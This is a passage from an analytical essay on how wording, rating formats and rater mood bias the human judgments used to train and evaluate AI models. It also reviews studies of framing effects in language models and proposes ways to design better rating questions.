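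The evidence is better on whether to ask for ratings or comparisons. A rater may prefer one answer in a direct choice but give the other a higher score. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that psychologists have documented such reversals since 1971. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes a simple check for them in feedback on language models. If someone gives answer A a 5 and answer B a 4, the ratings imply a preference for A, which researchers can compare with a direct choice between the two.

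In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged the same paintings on the same qualities, once by rating them from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between pairs. The researchers turned each expert's judgments into a ranking of 50 paintings and measured how well the five experts' rankings agreed. The rankings agreed more closely when they came from pairwise choices, which also did better than ratings on three other measures. The advantage remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgments and the number of experts.

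A likely reason is that people use scales differently. If one expert gives a good painting a 3 and another gives it a 4, their scores disagree even if they would choose the same painting from every pair. Comparisons avoid that problem but don't show whether the preferred painting is any good, and the paper recommends using both scores and comparisons. People who rate chatbot answers probably also use scales differently, but a study of five experts judging paintings can't show how much this affects chatbot ratings.

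### The same model with a different introduction

Users of a chatbot usually know its name and reputation before they try it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested how much this knowledge affects their opinion of it. They gave each of 162 people in the United States one of six language models: a weak, a middling and a strong model from each of two families, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude.

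Participants first saw a page describing their model, with its name, release year and ability scores. The researchers paired every model with every description in its family. A third of participants therefore read an accurate description, a third read that their model was stronger than it was (the oversold group), and a third read that it was weaker (the undersold group). Participants rated the model before using it and again after three tasks: recreating an image, writing a message to a potential employer and inventing funny acronyms.

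| Description | Usefulness and ease of use before trying the model (1–5) | Intelligence before trying the model (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The gap between the oversold and undersold groups was d = 0.43 for usefulness and ease of use, and d = 0.66 for intelligence. The second figure is about as large as the framing effect in the disease problem, but the two are not comparable because the descriptions here were not equivalent. They made different claims about which model people had, and some were false. Participants had also passed a short check on what they had read. Someone who has just read that a model is the best in its family and knows nothing else about it should expect more from it.

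People's ratings after using the model are therefore more informative. The oversold group lowered their ratings and the undersold group raised theirs, so the gap narrowed but did not close. This resembles the ground beef experiment, in which the label mattered less once people had tasted the meat. However, the paper's main text gives no significance test for the remaining gap, so it is unclear whether any of it would recur.

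The groups also used different models. Two-thirds of the oversold group had the weakest model in its family and the rest had the middle one, while two-thirds of the undersold group had the strongest. If participants noticed the difference in quality, it should have helped close or even reverse the gap, which makes a lasting gap more impressive. In the acronym task, the oversold group sent more and shorter messages, and their final acronyms were closer to the model's suggestions. This may have been because of the description, the weaker model, or both.

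The description had no significant effect on the quality of people's work, whereas stronger models led to better work. How people's opinion of the model changed was predicted by whether it had met their expectations and by how much confidence they had gained in working with it, but not significantly by the quality of their work. Morabito and colleagues conclude that users' ratings measure how expectations are managed at least as much as they measure the model itself.

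That claim is stronger than their evidence supports. They compared the quality of people's work with the change in their ratings, not with the ratings themselves. They also used another language model to score the work, and its scores correlated only modestly with those of human judges (about 0.30). Scores that noisy could hide a real link between quality and opinion.

Hiding the model's name should prevent much of this problem when people compare answers. Morabito and colleagues recommend this, but add that it works only if users can't recognise the model by its writing style.

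### Checking an answer after seeing it

Overseers often know an AI system's conclusion before they start checking it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects overseers' judgment. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Like a framing effect, it can make a judgment depend on how someone first encounters a problem, but it is not a framing effect, because an AI's answer gives the overseer new information.

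In the first of two experiments, 192 people each answered four difficult questions, discussed each one with a language model, and then answered again. The questions had two possible answers and covered medicine, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew the model was usually but not always right. It had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly beforehand.

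After the conversation, people moved towards the model's answer. On average, the odds they gave that answer rose about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. Their final accuracy was 71%, slightly below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the model's answer.

Half of the participants had also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. This did not significantly improve their accuracy overall, but these participants did better than the others on questions the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs replication. If the result is replicated, it would suggest that overseers benefit from seeing arguments against an answer as well as for it.

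In the second experiment, people had far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they gave an initial opinion, read a language model's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. The model was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to investigate, written by the same model, but this did not improve their accuracy (73%, compared with 74% without the list).

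After their research, people became more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later wave of the experiment, in which most correct answers earned a $15 bonus. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. A wrong answer can contain many correct statements, so someone who checks those first may come to trust the conclusion too.

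It was reasonable for participants to trust the model at first, because they knew it was usually right. Their increased confidence after research looks more like bias, but the experiment can't establish that the model's answer caused it. The questions were hard, and people who had never seen that answer might have found the same misleading evidence and become just as confident. To test this, the researchers would have needed to randomly assign some participants to work without the model's answer.

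Ten people, recruited separately, did the research with no help from an AI. They averaged 73% accuracy, about the same as the others. With so few people, the margin of error is roughly 9 percentage points either way, so seeing the answer could have moderately raised or lowered people's accuracy.

### Tired, upset or cheerful raters

There is very little evidence on whether raters' moods affect their judgments. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that they do and propose a way to test this, but have no data from raters. They acknowledge that direct evidence from preference ranking "remains limited". Most of their evidence on strain in this kind of work comes from content moderation, in which people review violent and abusive material, often for low pay and with little support.

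They suggest that raters under prolonged strain will prefer answers that offer immediate emotional support and are slow to redirect the user. The strain might carry over from moderation jobs or come from ranking answers to prompts about abuse or suicide. Prolonged strain is different from a passing mood, though, and not all of it is incidental. A rater's distress at a prompt about suicide is related to the answer she is judging. It becomes incidental if it affects how she judges the next answer, such as one about a cake recipe.

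The most direct of their five predictions is that a rater's preference for such answers will grow as the rater sees more distressing material. Only companies with records of individual raters can test this. Even in those records, a gradual change could come from practice, new instructions or a different mix of prompts. Outsiders can check whether some chatbots are especially quick to comfort distressed users, but that would be weak evidence about raters' moods, because a company may have wanted a comforting chatbot.

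*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) presents a method for assigning items to annotators based partly on their mood and fatigue, but the annotators were simulated. The researchers programmed their moods to vary over two working days and their fatigue to grow as they labelled more items. The results therefore depend on the researchers' assumptions about how mood and fatigue affect people.

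The older laboratory experiments can't fill this gap, because participants mostly answered questions about their lives, risks or wrongdoers, and the results differed by kind of judgment. Raters often choose between two answers, so a good mood that made both seem better by the same amount would not change their choice. It could still change their scores if they rated each answer separately.

A company could test this by randomly assigning raters to start with distressing or neutral prompts, then having everyone compare the same pairs of answers on unrelated topics. It should ask only some of the raters how they feel before the comparisons, since asking people about a mood can remove its effect. Repeating a few pairs later in the session would show how often raters change their minds anyway.

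## How good a standard for AI is human judgment that shifts with wording and mood?

A large group's average judgment can be accurate even when most of its members are not, because the errors of harsh and lenient raters partly cancel. Framing effects are a bigger problem because one wording pushes many people in the same direction, so averaging doesn't cancel the error. A bad mood shared by all the raters has the same effect.

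### More raters don't remove a shared bias

In DeKay's experiment with complete and incomplete descriptions, 76.2% of people chose the sure option under the standard gain wording and 52.5% under the standard loss wording. Suppose a company puts each wording to 1,000 raters and gets the same percentages. Each percentage would have a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so chance couldn't explain a gap of almost 24. With 100,000 raters per wording, the sampling error would fall to about 0.15 points, but the gap would stay the same. A company that used only the loss wording wouldn't see the gap, and adding raters would only make it more certain that 52.5% of people prefer the sure option.

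The same arithmetic applies to moods. If raters score an answer from 0 to 100, then:

typical error of the average = √(shared² + individual² / number of raters)

Suppose a rater's own mood typically moves her score by 10 points ("individual"), and a mood common to all the raters moves everyone's score by 2 points ("shared"). These numbers are invented. The typical error in the average score is then 2.2 points with 100 raters and 2.0 with 10,000. Without the shared mood, it would fall from 1 point to 0.1.

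Wording is probably a more serious source of shared bias among raters than mood, because mood effects on most judgments seem to be small. Raters might still share a mood after spending a morning on the same distressing prompts.

### What a reward model would learn

A reward model has to turn raters' choices into scores. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry formula, a logistic curve that links the gap between two scores to the share of people who prefer the first option:

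share preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Working backwards from the share gives the gap:

score of A − score of B = ln(share / (1 − share))

The table applies this to DeKay's results, with the sure option as A.

| Wording the raters read | Chose the sure option | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gain wording | 76.2% | 1.16 |
| Standard loss wording | 52.5% | 0.10 |
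| Half of the raters read each standard wording | 64.4% | 0.59 |
| Both options described completely, gain wording | 75.0% | 1.10 |
| Both options described completely, loss wording | 65.1% | 0.62 |

A reward model trained on the gain-wording choices would learn that people prefer the sure option by odds of 3.2 to 1, while one trained on the loss-wording choices would learn that they have little preference either way. This is only an illustration, since nobody trained a reward model on these choices, and a real one learns from many different prompts at once.

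The effect of wording on a reward model also depends on where the wording appears. If the frame is in the user's prompt, it is part of the reward model's input, and the model may learn to favour the sure option when the prompt mentions survivors, which would copy the framing effect. If the frame is in the instructions to raters, such as a request to pick the worse answer instead of the better one, it is normally not in the model's input, so training treats any effect of the instructions as a property of the answers.

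### Which answer should the system match?

Averaging over frames is the simplest policy, and a company follows it by default whenever its data include several wordings. But the result depends on how many raters see each wording. If nine in ten read the gain wording, the learned gap is 1.04 instead of 0.59, and there is no obvious reason to prefer either mix.

The economists Goldin and Reck, in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2020), start instead from people whose choices don't depend on the frame. If everyone who switches in DeKay's experiment switches in the expected direction, 52.5% of people would take the sure option under both wordings and 23.8% would gamble under both, so 69% of the consistent people prefer the sure option. But this doesn't show what the 24% who switch want. The assumption can also fail, as it did in Tversky and Kahneman's lottery problems, where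 some people switched the other way.

Another policy is to trust the answers people give to the fullest description. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend that people give AI systems both the chance of success and the chance of failure. A full description also gives raters less reason to guess what the writer was hinting at. But it doesn't always produce a single answer. The complete descriptions in the table still give gaps of 1.10 and 0.62.

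Others would trust reflective judgment. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi argued that only a person's "true" preferences count, meaning those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. This gives a clear reason to discount an answer someone gave because she was angry about something else. It helps less with framing effects, because people confronted with their conflicting answers to the disease problem often stayed torn, and asking philosophers to reflect did not noticeably shrink the effect.

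The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), argued that people often form a preference while answering the question. If so, even a better question may have no earlier preference to uncover. Some writers therefore look for a different standard. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), the economist Robert Sugden proposes judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, whether or not their preferences are coherent. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), argue that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles, such as assistant, and that the people affected should be able to agree on those norms. But people must also judge what a good assistant would do, and wording can influence that judgment too.

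The fullest description seems the best starting point, because it at least removes disagreement caused by omitted information. If answers still differ with the wording, a developer has learned that people have no settled preference strong enough to withstand rewording, which a single score would not show.

### Language models show framing effects too

If raters' choices depend on wording, a system trained on those choices might learn the same dependence. Researchers have found framing effects in many language models, some larger than those usually found in people.

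Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave six models from 2024 and 2025 four problems similar to the disease problem, each with a gain version and a loss version. The models answered without a separate reasoning step. All six chose the sure option less often under the loss wording, and the drop ranged from 27 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 79 (Llama 4 Maverick). The usual gap in people is a little over 20 points.

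The researchers also tested 198 students, who showed a 19-point gap between the gain and loss problems when they had read little or no extra information about the options. This is a poor comparison with the models because the students always saw two problems about gains first and then two different problems about losses, so the gap could be due to the topics or the order rather than the framing.

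A model's result on one problem may not predict much about its result on the next. Paraphrasing the problems without changing the frame moved the gap by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. When GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could read extra information, most of their remaining framing effect came from one scenario, an outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain". That scenario closely resembles the disease problem, which may appear many times in the models' training data.

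*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gives another reason to suspect that familiar problems are misleading. On the original version of a framing task, the loss wording added 34 points to the probability that a model called Jev assigned to the risky option, but on an edited version it lowered that probability by 11 points. Jev still favoured the certain option in all 1,000 responses to the edited version, so a researcher who counted only its choices would have found no effect.

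#### Bias or noise?

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a different answer to a reworded prompt isn't necessarily a framing effect. Zhang and colleagues measured both this variation and the effect of framing. They wrote 240 scenarios about medicine, money, careers and legal disputes, and asked seven models whether to go ahead with an action. Each scenario had two versions, one giving the chance of success and the other the chance of failure.

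The advice changed category (yes, no or uncertain) in 32.4% of cases, but it switched between yes and no in only 0.6%. The most common change was from uncertain, when the prompt gave the chance of success, to no, when it gave the chance of failure.

Zhang and colleagues also tested three of the models by giving them each version three times. Answers to the same wording disagreed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for different wordings, so noise explains only a small part of the effect. The human ratings in PluriHarms lacked this control.

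#### Are reasoning models immune?

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on choices between gambles. Models trained for mathematical reasoning barely reacted to whether the gambles involved gains or losses, while conversational models reacted strongly, and more than people did.

However, a chooser gets a perfect consistency score in the study by always picking one gamble when the amounts are gains and the other when they are losses. Someone maximising the average payoff would choose this way, but the score doesn't test description invariance, because winning $100 and losing $100 are different outcomes. A person who plays safe with gains and gambles with losses, as people typically do in the disease problem, could also get a perfect score. So the result doesn't show that people are less susceptible to framing than conversational models.

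Reasoning models aren't necessarily immune to framing. Ge and colleagues classed Gemini 2.5 Pro among the steady models, but its advice changed category in 33% of Zhang and colleagues' main comparisons and in 14% of their comparisons with more conversational prompts. Reasoning probably helps most when there is a payoff to calculate, and less with questions such as whether to sue a landlord.

It is also unclear whether raters cause the models' framing effects. *CogBias* (2026) cites two studies from 2024 as finding that the effects are similar to people's and sometimes larger in models trained to follow instructions. But Ge and colleagues compared open models at successive stages of training and found that the stage using preference comparisons had no systematic effect. Models could also have learned the pattern from ordinary human writing.

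### Making a model harder to sway

*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, May 2026) proposes reducing framing sensitivity through "value alignment", which here means alignment with the model's own values. The researchers ask a model what values it uses to make decisions and record the pattern of internal activity that goes with its answer. When the model later faces a decision, they tell it to let its core values guide it, and they push its internal activity towards the recorded pattern. They also remove patterns associated with urgent or vivid wording.

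One study tested three small models on moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicts between social roles. After the intervention, the rate at which reframing a case changed the decision fell from 28.6% to 13.2% for a Llama model, from 21.9% to 18.2% for a Mistral model and from 32.3% to 21.1% for a Qwen model.

Framing didn't cause all of those changes. In the comparison for value-laden wording, reframing changed 36% to 47% of decisions, but ordinary paraphrases also changed 18% to 22%. Vivid wording changed no more decisions than paraphrases did. Many of the frames also weren't equivalent descriptions. A post is "unsafe for people" in one version of a case and "a contested idea raising an open debate" in another. These descriptions give different reasons for a decision, which is closer to emphasis framing, and a thoughtful person might well respond to the difference.

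Greater consistency did not always mean better decisions. Accuracy on triage rose by up to 8 points. On conflicts between social roles, it rose for the Qwen model but fell for the Llama model by 5 to 14 points, depending on the kind of frame. With value-laden wording, the Mistral model's accuracy on these conflicts fell by 19 points to 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. The paper also reports success with a much larger model, but the percentages in the table for that result add up to well over 100, so the result can't be relied on.

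#### Better, or just less like people?

A model that advised against everything would be unaffected by frames, but it would be useless. Resisting a frame is therefore only a minimum requirement for good advice, and it applies only when the descriptions are equivalent. If a patient says that her surgeon stressed the failure rate, for example, that emphasis may be worth taking into account.

How closely a model should match human judgment depends on its job. A model that predicts how voters will respond to a ballot question should reproduce their framing effects, or its predictions will be wrong. A model that advises a patient shouldn't recommend surgery just because she quoted the survival rate. In Ge and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning models were close to maximising the average payoff and less like people than the conversational models. That is an improvement for a user who wants the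 highest average payoff, but someone who can't afford a loss may reasonably prefer the safer gamble.

Overall accuracy isn't enough to answer the question either. De Lima and colleagues trained models whose accuracy stayed about the same while the false claims they accepted changed with the style of wording.

### Writing better rating questions

The evidence best supports asking the question in several ways and reporting each result as well as the average. If a company divides 2,000 raters among ten wordings, its overall percentage is about as precise as if they had all read the same one. The figure for each wording has a sampling error of about 3.4 points, which is small enough to detect a gap like DeKay's.

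The versions have to frame the outcome in different ways, however. Ten versions that all describe the outcome in deaths could produce very similar answers that share a bias. Models' results also depend on the particular problem, so tests of AI systems should vary the scenario as well, and include some that don't resemble textbook examples.

Raters should also see some identical items twice, as the models did in Zhang and colleagues' test, to show how much their answers vary even when the item doesn't change. The repeats need to be far enough apart that people don't remember their first answers.

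A question that involves probabilities should give the chances of both the good and the bad outcome. In Zhang and colleagues' test, doing this reduced how often models changed their advice with the framing from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the level of noise. Telling the models to look past the framing reduced it only to 22.8%. Complete descriptions also reduce the effect in people but don't remove it. Most comparisons of chatbot answers don't involve probabilities that could be completed this way, and extra information is not a substitute. When Chandramouli and Gernand let models read up to four cards of further details, GPT-4o-mini's framing gap was 60 points with no cards and 66 with four.

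A company can shuffle the order of prompts and have raters judge each pair of answers on different days, after different kinds of work. Raters are then less likely to share a mood when they judge the same pair, so averaging their ratings removes more of mood's effect. The benefit of averaging follows from the arithmetic, but nobody has tested whether this method improves the ratings, and it can't help when something has put the whole workforce in the same mood for weeks.
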